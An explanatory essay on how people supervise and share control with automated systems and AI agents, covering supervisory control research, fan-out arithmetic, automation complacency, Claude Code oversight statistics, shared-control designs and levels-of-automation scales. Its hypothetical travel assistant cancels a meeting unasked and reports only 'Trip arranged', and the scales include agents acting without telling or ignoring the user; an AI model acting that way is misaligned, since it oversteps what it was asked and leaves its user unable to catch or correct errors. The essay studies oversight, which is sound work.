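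The experiments were small, with three people doing four of the tasks and only one person doing the valve and the digging. Brooks himself was the experienced operator, with over 200 hours of practice. He and Sheridan did not test whether the differences in time were statistically significant. They calculated the supervised times for the nut and the valve by adding the time people took to reach the object by hand to the time the computer took for the rest. They also left out the time needed to write the programs, which favours supervision unless the operator repeats the task often.

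In another respect, the test put supervision at a disadvantage, because the signal was immediate and the picture clear. Ferrell and Sheridan had invented the method to deal with signal delay. Brooks and Sheridan expected supervision to do even better with a delay, but had not yet tested this. They had let participants rest between manual runs because the participants complained of fatigue and boredom. Nobody complained during the supervised trials, and Brooks and Sheridan realised only afterwards that they had run those back to back.

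Sheridan and Verplank had predicted that supervision would be slower than manual control for simple tasks, because instructing the computer takes time, and faster for complex ones. The SUPERMAN results neither confirmed nor refuted this, since Brooks and Sheridan had no independent measure of task complexity. The prediction is still plausible for agents. A traveller who knows which train she wants can probably buy the ticket faster than she can explain what she wants and check the result. She is much more likely to save time by delegating if she has to coordinate five colleagues, three cities and a visa.

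### What limits a supervisor

In 1983 nine experts met in Florida to discuss how to study supervisors. In their report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (edited by Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), they concluded that supervisory control relieves people of steering but still depends on their decisions and is vulnerable to mistakes in them. They admitted that they knew little about how errors arise between a person and a computer.

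One limit is that the supervisor sees only part of what happens. In the scheme Brooks and Sheridan describe, the remote computer passes on only what effective supervision requires and leaves out most of the detail. Leaving out detail is the point of delegating, but somebody has to decide in advance which details matter. The traveller relies on the assistant's account of its own work, so if it reports "Trip arranged, ticket attached" and does not mention the cancelled meeting, she has no reason to look further.

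An agent's speed also limits supervision. An agent can make ten tool calls while its supervisor reads about the first, so she can step in between actions only if the harness holds back the important ones or the agent works slowly enough for her to follow.

The user also has to know enough to judge what she sees. Most people can tell that a train at 5:10 is too early, but someone who asks an agent to change the security settings of a web server may be unable to tell a correct change from a dangerous one. Watching more closely would not help much, so the task needs a more knowledgeable supervisor or an agent with less access.

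### How many agents can one person oversee?

Many people now run several agents at once, so the supervisor's time becomes scarce. Researchers who study teams of robots, among them Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, have a formula for fan-out, the number of agents one person can handle. It uses the unattended time, which is how long an agent can work usefully before it needs a person, and the attention time, which is how long the person then spends on it.

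Suppose an agent can work unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. While it works, the operator has 20 minutes for other agents, which is enough for 20 ÷ 4 = 5 of them. Adding the agent she started with gives 6:

**number of agents = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1**

She deals with the first agent from minute 0 to minute 4, the second from minute 4 to minute 8, and so on until she finishes with the sixth at minute 24. At that point the first agent has worked alone for 20 minutes and needs her again.

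In practice she can't switch between agents instantly. If she needs a minute to remember what an agent was doing, and the agent waits in the meantime, each visit takes 5 minutes instead of 4, and the number of agents she can oversee falls to 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) simulated one person overseeing several drones and found that including waiting times cut the predicted number by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because the operator had lost track of the situation and didn't realise that a drone needed her.

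The formula assumes that the agents are alike, work independently and need attention at regular intervals. In practice, two agents may need help at the same moment, and one then has to wait. Suppose the averages stay at 20 and 4 minutes but both times vary at random, following the exponential distribution commonly used in queueing theory. With six agents, an agent that needs help then waits almost 6 minutes on average for the operator, even though the operator has nothing to do for nearly a fifth of the time. An agent that is comparing hotels can wait that long, but one that has stopped halfway through moving a customer database perhaps can't.

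The formula also assumes that the operator never rests and that her attention is as good in the afternoon as in the morning. If she needs a quarter of her time for breaks and her own work, she can supervise four agents instead of six.

The most doubtful assumption is that an agent stops, or at least gives a sign, when it needs a person. This is reasonable for a robot that gets stuck in a corner. But an agent that wrongly cancels a meeting after 40 seconds can keep working for another 19 minutes without showing its supervisor that anything is wrong. The formula should therefore use the time the agent can safely be left alone, which may be much shorter than the time it can keep working. Using the longer time gives a larger number of agents per supervisor, but less control over each.

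The number of agents a user can manage also varies with the task. If an agent works for 45 seconds, the median for a Claude Code turn, and its user needs 45 seconds to read the result and reply, she can manage two agents. If it works safely for 45 minutes and needs 5 minutes of review, she can manage ten.

### Watching when nothing happens

In *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983), the US National Research Council described a new kind of job in which a person has great responsibility and, most of the time, very little to do. The operator of a nuclear power station may watch steady dials for months and then have minutes to deal with an emergency. Calculations of attention time do not capture this problem, because the operator has plenty of time but lacks a reason to keep looking.

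The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers often automate a task because they consider people slow and unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate. Sheridan similarly said that engineers automate what they understand and hope the human supervisor will take care of the rest. The supervisor therefore has to handle the hardest cases without the practice that the easy ones used to provide.

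Bainbridge pointed out that skills decline when people don't use them, so experienced operators who have only monitored for several years may be inexperienced again when they have to take over. She also doubted that people can monitor well, because studies suggested that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the person can't check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

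Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how reliable automation affects attention in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). They had 40 people use a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participants were supposed to notice and correct.

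The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants. For others, the system alternated every ten minutes between catching seven in eight faults and catching little more than half. Participants whose system varied noticed 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% among those whose system was consistent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes, so people soon stopped checking.

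In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they detected the missed faults very well whether or not the reliability changed. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read, and people missed faults mainly when other work competed for their attention. People who use an agent so that they can do something else risk missing its mistakes in the same way. The participants were in a laboratory, though, and a missed fault had no consequences for them, whereas a traveller has a good reason to check her ticket. But even the more reliable system missed one fault in eight. A good assistant may go wrong far less often, which would give its user even less reason to check.

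Occasional manual work is a better way to get people to watch an agent carefully than making the agent less reliable. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested a similar idea in 1996 and found that people monitored an automatic system better after doing its task themselves for a while. The traveller could likewise book an occasional trip herself. She would stay familiar with the airline's site and the usual prices, and would be more likely to notice when the assistant gets a price wrong. Few people will do this for long if the assistant works well, so it seems more realistic for workplaces, where an employer can require it.

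### How people supervise agents now

The best evidence on how people supervise agents in practice comes from Claude Code, whose users change their methods as they gain experience. Experienced users choose full automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but Anthropic found that they also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

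Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach would then be supervisory control much as Ferrell and Sheridan imagined it. Part of the change may occur because users need time to find the setting that turns off approval prompts. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

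Users' reasons for interrupting fit the picture of an active supervisor fairly well. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Some interruptions had little to do with errors. In 7%, the user had already received enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its staff from checking the results against the underlying conversations.

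Among users at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These users are probably better than most at judging when to leave the agent alone.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. There appeared to be some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is harder when there are hundreds of them. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Bainbridge would have worried about this drop, because a complex task offers more opportunities for error and gets less supervision at each step.

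None of these figures shows how many errors people missed. Parasuraman and his colleagues could calculate a detection rate because they knew about every fault in the simulator. Anthropic knows when users interrupted but not when they should have, so the 91% of turns that experienced users left alone may include many in which nothing went wrong and some in which users missed an error. A rising rate of interruption could mean that people have become more alert, or that they now let the agent make mistakes that an approval prompt would have prevented.

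The experienced users are also unusual. Anthropic compared people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it long before they reached that number. The figures therefore do not show that an ordinary user will become a more active supervisor with practice. They may also be a poor guide to work outside software, since a traveller can't run a test to find out whether her colleagues will mind a cancelled meeting.

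Some people already spend a large part of the week supervising an agent. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later analysis by Anthropic. That is far longer than the 20 minutes after which attention declined in the flight simulator, though programmers talking to an agent have more to keep them alert than people watching a gauge.

Anthropic concludes that lawmakers should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It says lawmakers should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the research on attention gives some independent support to its doubts about constant checking. The same research casts equal doubt on its preferred alternative, because a user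 who has switched off the prompts and turned to other work is in much the same position as the people in the simulator who missed two out of three faults.

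## Shared control: the person and the program acting at the same time

A supervisor who turns to other work tends to miss the program's mistakes. Shared control avoids this by keeping the person involved in the action. In their 1978 report, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished it from traded control, in which the person and the program take turns. A driver and her car share control of the steering when a motor in the steering column nudges the wheel while she steers.

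### What counts as sharing

Engineers used the term "shared control" loosely for decades, often without defining it. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (2018), Abbink, Carlson and colleagues proposed a stricter definition. A person and a robot must interact at the same time, in a continuous cycle of perceiving and acting, on a changing task that either could carry out alone under ideal conditions.

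This definition excludes many familiar technologies. A car that drives itself until it returns control to the driver uses traded control. A lane-departure beep is only a warning, because the driver still does all the steering. A program that suggests a route supports a decision but doesn't carry it out. Stability control is also excluded when it corrects a skid faster than any driver could, because the driver could not do that task alone. A photographer who frames a picture while her camera focuses is a borderline case. She fits an older definition of Sheridan's, in which a person controls some variables directly and supervises others, but she and the camera control different variables.

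Abbink and colleagues add three axioms, which work as rules for designers:

1. The person's and the robot's efforts should combine into one action, decision or plan, and each side should perceive directly how the other is changing what it set out to do, without waiting to see how the vehicle responds.
2. Sharing does most for safety where conditions can quickly move beyond what the designers planned for. It does most for performance where the person's own ability is the main limit and the robot can make up for it.
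3. Anyone who evaluates the system should test it outside the conditions it was built for as well as inside them.

Trading control is better than sharing it when the robot can reliably recognise every situation that needs a person and call her early enough for her to understand it and respond. She can then safely do something else until it calls. Few agents meet that condition today, because they often give no sign when they go wrong.

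### Mixing two commands

The simplest way to share control is to let the person and the program each propose a command and carry out a weighted average. Engineers call this input mixing. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the usual formula, in which *a* is the person's weight, a number between 0 and 1:

**command = a × (person's input) + (1 − a) × (program's input)**

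If the person's weight is 1, the person has full control, and if it is 0, the program does. Suppose a car is drifting to the left. The tired driver steers 2 degrees to the right, and the program computes that 6 degrees would be better. With equal weights, the wheels turn by 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 degrees. With a weight of 0.75 for the driver, they turn by 3 degrees.

The formula works here because the driver and the program are steering in the same direction and differ only in how far. It can fail when there is an obstacle in the middle of the road with room to pass on either side. If the driver steers 10 degrees left and the program steers 10 degrees right, the two commands cancel out under equal weights, and the car drives straight into the obstacle.

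Other weights don't help much. If the car needs to turn by at least 8 degrees to clear the obstacle, this is what happens:

| Person's weight | Combined steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 degrees left | Passes on the left |
| 0.9 | 8 degrees left | Just passes on the left |
| 0.7 | 4 degrees left | Hits the obstacle |
| 0.5 | 0 degrees | Hits the obstacle |
| 0.3 | 4 degrees right | Hits the obstacle |
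| 0.1 | 8 degrees right | Just passes on the right |

Averaging two good plans can produce a bad one. The car gets through only if either the person or the program has at least 90% of the authority, so control is hardly shared.

A real driver would notice that the car was going straight and steer harder. If the two inputs had equal weight and the program kept its own steering input unchanged, she would have to steer 30 degrees to the left to get the 10 she wanted. But she would learn this only from the car's movement, which breaks the first axiom, and the obstacle would be closer by then. Abbink and colleagues criticise input mixing because it hides what the program is doing unless the designer adds feedback, and because the program computes the mixture and so has final control over the steering.

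Users sometimes want the program's part to be hidden. In experimental heart surgery, a robot moves its instruments in time with the heartbeat, so the surgeon can work as if the heart were still. As long as the robot tracks the heart properly, she gains nothing from feeling each correction.

### Pushing on the same wheel

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, the person and the program both apply force to the same physical control. In a car, for example, a motor turns the steering wheel towards the course the program has computed while the driver holds the wheel. The wheel can only be in one position at a time, and that position steers the car.

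At the obstacle, the driver might pull to the left with a torque of 3 newton metres while the motor pulls to the right with the same torque. The wheel stays in the middle, so this method can end in deadlock too. But here the driver feels the resistance at once, and she can either give way and pass on the right or pull harder. If the designer has limited the motor to 3 newton metres, she can turn the wheel her way by pulling with more than that. The designer therefore decides in advance how much authority she has by setting the motor's maximum torque.

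Two surgical robots that Abbink and colleagues describe show how shared control differs from supervision. ROBODOC, a robot for joint replacements, shapes the bone by itself, following a plan the surgeon has approved, while she watches and can abort. With RIO, the surgeon moves the cutting tool herself and feels nothing from the robot until the tool begins to leave the planned area. The arm then resists, which enforces the limit and lets her feel it as she reaches it.

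### Changing the weight as the program learns the goal

A fixed weight gives the program the same influence whether or not it can identify the person's goal. In 2013, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa proposed policy blending, in which the program estimates the goal from the person's movements and helps more as the estimate becomes more certain. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) illustrates this by measuring confidence as the probability of the most likely goal minus that of the least likely. With two goals, confidence is 0 when they are equally likely and 1 when one is certain.

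In a simple version of the obstacle example, the program's weight equals its confidence. At first the program assigns equal probability to left and right, so its weight is 0 and the car follows the driver, 10 degrees to the left. As she keeps steering left, the program's estimate of the probability that she wants to pass on the left rises to 90%. Its confidence is now 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves her a weight of 0.2. The deadlock is gone because the program now shares her goal and computes the best way to pass on the left, say 12 degrees. The wheels turn by 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6 degrees to the left.

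The drawback is that she has only a fifth of the control left. Suppose she notices a cyclist on the left and steers 10 degrees to the right. Until the program revises its estimate, the wheels turn by 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 10 = 7.6 degrees to the left, towards the cyclist. Policy blending takes the most control from the person when the program's confidence in its estimate is highest, even if that estimate is wrong.

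Later designs try to reduce this problem. A program that only compares the goals on its list may assign a high probability to one of them even when the person wants something else. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) therefore bases the weight on how well the most likely goal explains the person's movements. If it explains them poorly, she keeps more control. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it learns a task, gives the person more control when her movement differs from the robot's, when the robot's prediction is uncertain, or when she pushes hard. In the case of the cyclist, such a rule might raise the driver's weight from 0.2 to 0.9, and the wheels would turn 7.8 degrees to the right. The method changes the weight gradually so that the person can adjust, which suits a robot arm better than a car that must avoid an imminent collision.

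*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) notes that the weight used to blend the person's commands with the program's is usually hard to compute, because it depends on the task, on the person's skill, intentions and preferences, and on how uncertain the robot's plan is. Sometimes the program can help without guessing the person's goal. The 2017 work on hindsight optimisation points out that if two goals both lie ahead, moving forward helps with either. Similarly, braking before an obstacle would help whichever side the driver chose to pass it on.

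### When the program supervises the person

In shared control, the program sometimes supervises the person. Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, classified 55 shared control systems, from video games to surgical robots, partly by who supervises whom. By their classification, the program supervises the person in 23 systems, the person supervises the program in 9, they supervise each other in 6, and neither supervises in 17.

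In all nine mobility aids, most of them powered wheelchairs, the program supervises the user. Their designers assume that a user who finds a joystick difficult will make mistakes, so the program corrects commands that would cause a collision. One chair averages the user's command with its own. Another builds a model of the user, infers where she wants to go and picks a command it predicts she will accept, which gives the chair more authority than the user. Designers of surgical robots generally assume instead that the surgeon knows best, so the robots filter out the tremor in her hand or hold her back at a boundary, but don't operate on her behalf.

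A wheelchair that prevents its user from driving into traffic may save her life, but it could also stop her from pushing a door open with her footrest. Abbink and colleagues suggest that users should be able to override the help unless safety is at stake. A banking program that detects signs of fraud could likewise delay a payment and ask the user to confirm it, but it should normally make the payment if she insists, since the money is hers.

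People can also feel more in control than they are. Cimolino and Graham describe Wired Muscle, a device that stimulates a person's forearm so that her hand closes on a falling ruler faster than it could alone. At full speed, the device would close her hand before she noticed the ruler falling, so its designers added a delay, and users still felt that they had caught the ruler themselves. Users' reports of feeling in control are therefore poor evidence of how much control they had.

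### Does sharing work better than taking turns?

Shared control ought to reduce the problems of supervision. A driver with her hands on the wheel is less likely to lose track of the road, and she doesn't have to take over suddenly. Abbink and colleagues hold this view but concede that solid evidence for it is lacking. Researchers had mostly compared shared control with manual control, so their results were little help in judging whether sharing control works better than trading it back and forth. They had also tested their systems in the conditions they were built for. Abbink and colleagues call this approach rather self-confirming and include their own work in the criticism.

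They cite one exception, from the expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Drivers in dense traffic tried both adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead by itself, and an accelerator pedal that pushed back against the foot as that car came closer. They preferred the pedal, mainly because the traffic kept forcing them to switch the cruise control off and on again. Their preference is a real advantage, but it doesn't measure safety, and the result might have been different on an empty road.

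Sharing control doesn't necessarily preserve skill either. People who practise a movement with constant guidance from a machine can come to depend on it, and some guidance changes the feel of the task so much that they learn the wrong thing. Bainbridge's worry about operators losing their skills therefore applies to shared control too, though probably less strongly than to pure monitoring.

### Sharing without a steering wheel

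For most of what an agent does, software can't average the person's input with the agent's and has to combine them in some other way. If the traveller wants the 8:00 train and her assistant proposes the 9:00, the average is 8:30, when there may be no train. Similarly, if one of them wants to cancel a meeting and the other wants to keep it, there is no halfway option.

A person can share in the decisions and leave the execution to the program. Terken and Pfleging (2020), in *Toward Shared Control Between Automated Vehicles and Users*, propose this for self-driving cars. The passenger would not steer or use the pedals, but she could tell the car to overtake two slow lorries before the exit, take a shortcut she knows, or move off first when several cars at a junction are all waiting for one another. The proposal is based on an analysis of likely situations, not on tests. Some of the situations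 also show why the passenger shouldn't always get her way. In one, she tells the car to edge into a stream of pedestrians who have right of way and haven't agreed to let it in.

A person and an agent can share control in at least three ways. They can write the plan together, the person can edit the agent's results while it continues to work, or they can divide the steps, with the assistant comparing trains while the traveller asks her colleagues whether the meeting can move. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that agents could borrow decision rules from research on shared control to determine when to act, when to ask and when to hand back control. They note that these rules would have to account for uncertain results, actions that are hard to reverse, and people who are not available. A rule that gives the program more freedom as its estimate of the goal becomes more certain is riskier here than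 in a car, because a driver can correct the steering a moment later but a user cannot take back an email sent on a confident but wrong guess.

### Magentic-UI: a shared plan and a shared browser

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how a user works with it:

1. The user types a task. If it is unclear, the program asks a question.
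2. The program proposes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps, or ask for changes in a message. Nothing starts until she accepts the plan.
3. The program carries out the steps in a browser that the user can see. If she clicks in the browser herself, the program stops and she has control until she hands it back.
4. The program can also give a step to the user, for example when a website asks for proof that she is human. Its instructions tell it to try everything else first.
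5. At the end, the user can check the result against the record of each step or ask further questions.

The second step could be valuable for the airport trip. If the plan includes "cancel the overlapping meeting", the traveller can delete that line before anyone receives a message. But this works only if the plan lists the cancellation. In three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had only two steps, and a step such as "make sure Friday morning is free" could easily hide a cancellation. As with any other instruction, something also has to make the program follow the plan.

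The researchers first tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web searches, files and calculations, with a second language model simulating the user. Working alone, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks. With a simulated user who had extra information about each task, it completed 51.9%, although it asked for help on only 10% of the tasks. With a simulated user who had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, it completed 42.6%.

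Part of this gain, which looks large for so little help, may not come from working together. When Magentic-UI failed to give an answer, the simulated user gave one instead, which happened in 18% of the tasks in the better-informed condition. The extra information also included a human-written plan for solving the task, which few real users would have. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current agents can do alone.

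Twelve people then used the system for an hour each. They had to run three tasks at once: order a pizza, collect tuna recipes in a file, and work out whether a family would save money with annual passes to an aquarium. They gave the system an average of 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, but only five of the twelve agreed that they would like to use it frequently. Many edited the plan before the system started on it, usually to add a personal preference, and one participant said joint planning was her favourite part in terms of safety.

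Changing the plan later was less reliable. Ten of the twelve participants tried it, with mixed success, and one complained that the program seemed to have a fixed idea of what to do. A user whose change has no effect may be worse off than one who could not make changes, because she may stop watching for the problem she thinks she has fixed. Participants also let known errors pass. One noticed that the program was taking the aquarium's prices from an unofficial site and decided to trust it anyway, even though she had been involved in the plan.

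### Cocoa: dividing the steps

Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets scientific researchers divide work with an agent. The researcher highlights a question in her project document, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it. She picks one and assigns each step to the agent or to herself. She might let the agent search for papers but choose the most important ones herself. When the agent reaches one of her steps, it waits for her to finish.

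She can also change what the agent produces. If a search returns ten papers, she can remove three, add another and let the agent continue from the corrected list. If she changes an early step, Cocoa can rerun the later ones or replace those that no longer make sense. She can have the agent pause after each step or continue until it needs her input.

Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with an ordinary chat window that used the same agent. Sixteen researchers used both on open questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat, and nobody rated it harder to steer than the chat. The two systems did not differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful their results were. Participants spent 34% of the session reading the agent's output in Cocoa, compared with 54% in the chat. They spent about 15% correcting output or doing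 steps themselves in Cocoa, compared with 3% on the nearest equivalent in the chat. They edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans.

The researchers took a more active part, which is the aim of shared control. The study didn't count errors, so it is unknown whether they caught more of them. The chat had neither an editable plan nor a way to divide the steps, so the study also can't show which feature made the difference.

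In the laboratory, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and one because he had too little time to do any himself. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more of the work for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments. One often kept the last step of a plan because it concerned the project's main new idea, which he didn't trust the agent with. Seven volunteers are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that a short test may underestimate how much control people want to keep.

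### Do these systems really share control?

Magentic-UI mostly uses traded control rather than shared control as Abbink and colleagues define it. The user and the program take turns in the browser, and the handover is quick because the program stops as soon as she clicks. Planning comes closer to shared control. Their first axiom allows people and machines to share a plan, and a list of steps shows the user how the program has interpreted her wishes before it acts. But the program proposes, the user edits and the program revises, so the two are still rarely active at the same time.

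Cocoa also trades control when the agent stops at a step assigned to the user. It shares control more when the agent continues without stopping. Two participants preferred this setting because they could check one step while the agent worked on the next. The person and the program then work on the same task at the same time, though they influence each other less directly than a driver and a steering-wheel motor do.

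Cimolino and Graham define shared control more widely than Abbink and colleagues do. They require a person and a program to control the same system in close cooperation through a common interface, which excludes a map application that only suggests destinations. They include Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, which drives on the motorway under the driver's supervision, whereas Abbink and colleagues say such cars use traded control. Magentic-UI's browser arguably counts as shared control under the wider definition.

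Whether a user's correction arrives in time matters more to her than what the form of control is called. Cocoa can let its agent continue without waiting for the researcher because the agent mostly searches and summarises. If she removes a paper from an early step, the agent can redo the later ones. A travel assistant could work the same way while it compares trains, with the traveller striking out departures as they appear. But once it has bought a ticket or written to her colleagues, repeating the step would only produce a second ticket or message. The assistant therefore has to stop and wait for her before taking those steps, even if control was shared until then.

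## Deciding how much to leave to the program, task by task

A single trip to the airport can combine several forms of control, so the traveller has to choose one for each task. Researchers have been making scales to describe such choices since 1978. The scales help people name the options, but a user also has to look closely at the task to pick one.

### Ten levels for a single decision

Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation because nobody could yet build an underwater robot that worked entirely on its own, and partial automation offered some of the benefits sooner. The table gives the levels in the short form that most people quote, using the choice of a train as an example.

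| Level | What the program does | Choosing the train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The traveller finds and books a train herself |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The assistant lists every train on Friday morning |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | It lists three trains that arrive in time |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the 7:40 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It buys the ticket once she says yes |
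| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | It buys the ticket in ten minutes unless she says no |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It buys the ticket and sends her the receipt |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It buys the ticket and tells her if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It buys the ticket and may or may not mention it |
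| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It buys the ticket whatever she says |

At level 5 the program buys a ticket only if the traveller approves, while at level 6 it buys one unless she objects, so she can end up with a ticket because her phone was off. At levels 7, 8 and 9 she has no say before the purchase, and the levels differ only in what the program tells her afterwards.

### Four stages and five roles

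Different stages of a task can have different levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The assistant might search the mailbox and rank the trains by itself, let the traveller choose, and then buy the ticket without further help.

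Parasuraman and colleagues choose the levels of automation by first looking at how it affects a person's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

Experiments suggest that it matters which stage of a task is automated. In the laboratory study *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people performed significantly worse when they and the system generated the options together than when either did so alone. When the system chose among the options, people had less work and a better grasp of the situation, but performance improved only slightly. The task changed quickly, so the result may not apply to planning a trip, but it is still a reason not to assume that sharing every stage is best.

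Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale on the role the agent leaves to its user:

1. An operator plans and decides, and the agent helps when she calls on it. (This is narrower than the usual sense of operator.)
2. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over any of its work.
3. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. She can ask for changes but may be unable to make them herself.
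4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants her to sign off an important action.
5. An observer can read the log and press an emergency off switch, but has no other influence.

A consultant and an approver differ in who makes the first suggestion. The assistant would ask a consultant how early she likes to be at the airport. It would tell an approver that it had picked the 7:40 flight and ask her to confirm.

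Feng and colleagues think the operator's role suits high-stakes expert work, and that the first two roles suit people who want to learn a skill. They recommend the approver's role for tasks with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They mainly argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its abilities. For example, a developer could make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let an agent that can only use a calculator run all day without consulting anyone.

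The level numbers don't carry over from one scale to another, so a buyer who hears that an agent is "level 3" should ask which scale the seller means. At level 3, the user is a consultant on Feng's scale but an equal collaborator with the AI on another scale in *Defining AI Agents*. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for granting agents permissions, an agent at level A3 carries out consequential actions by itself within set bounds. At the next level, A4, it can also pass some of its authority on to other agents, which the ten levels of 1978 do not cover.

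### Does more automation mean less control?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that the ten levels put human control and automation at opposite ends of one scale, which implies that a designer can increase one only by reducing the other. But a thermostat, for example, automates the heating and gives people better control of the temperature. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he proposes two separate scales, one for automation and one for human control, and says designers should often aim high on both.

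He illustrates this with four ways to give a hospital patient pain relief:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | A machine sets the dose from sensor readings |
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lock prevents overdoses | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine works out a suitable dose |

The last design gives the patient relief when she asks for it and adjusts the dose to her illness. She may have more control over her pain, but the machine now makes a decision about the dose that she made herself with the simple trigger. Shneiderman is therefore right about whole systems, but the trade-off still holds for a single choice, such as whether the traveller or the assistant picks the train.

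Sheridan and Verplank's scale originally covered only a single choice. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the title of the table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels run from less autonomy to more. "Autonomous" can mean that a machine manages without help or that it is free from outside direction. A machine that can do an entire task but never starts until someone asks is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second. A low level also doesn't always leave the person with more power. An assistant at level 3 offers the traveller three trains, but she can't choose the cheapest train if the assistant has left it out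 and she has no other way to find it. An assistant at level 7 that buys a refundable ticket and tells her at once may leave her freer.

One way to decide how much to leave to a program is to list, for each step, what the person and the program need from each other. Someone who approves an action needs to know what the action is, why the program chose it and how confident the program is. The list also shows what would be lost by changing who does what. For example, if a travel assistant picks a train instead of listing several, the traveller saves a minute but no longer sees the alternatives.

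The critics disagree on what should replace the scales. Johnson and colleagues want machines to become better teammates, while Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates and should support what people do. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022), he suggests that designers consider how much control people need over each part of a job. For instance, a car can largely park itself, but the driver should have full control when an emergency vehicle approaches, because she may have to follow a police officer's hand signals.

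He also suggests dividing control by time frame. In an aircraft, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans by the hour, and managers plan maintenance by the week. The traveller could similarly set a travel budget once a year, agree on a plan for each trip, and leave the assistant to reload a booking page that fails. She would then control only the very few actions that shape the rest.

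There is still a case for keeping the scales, because a regulator who wants stricter rules for more independent machines needs some way to rank them. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses Feng's five roles. It cites the levels of driving automation from SAE, the automotive engineers' society, as proof that a scale can give regulators and industry a common basis. Shneiderman, however, considers the SAE levels misleading for the same reason as the original ten.

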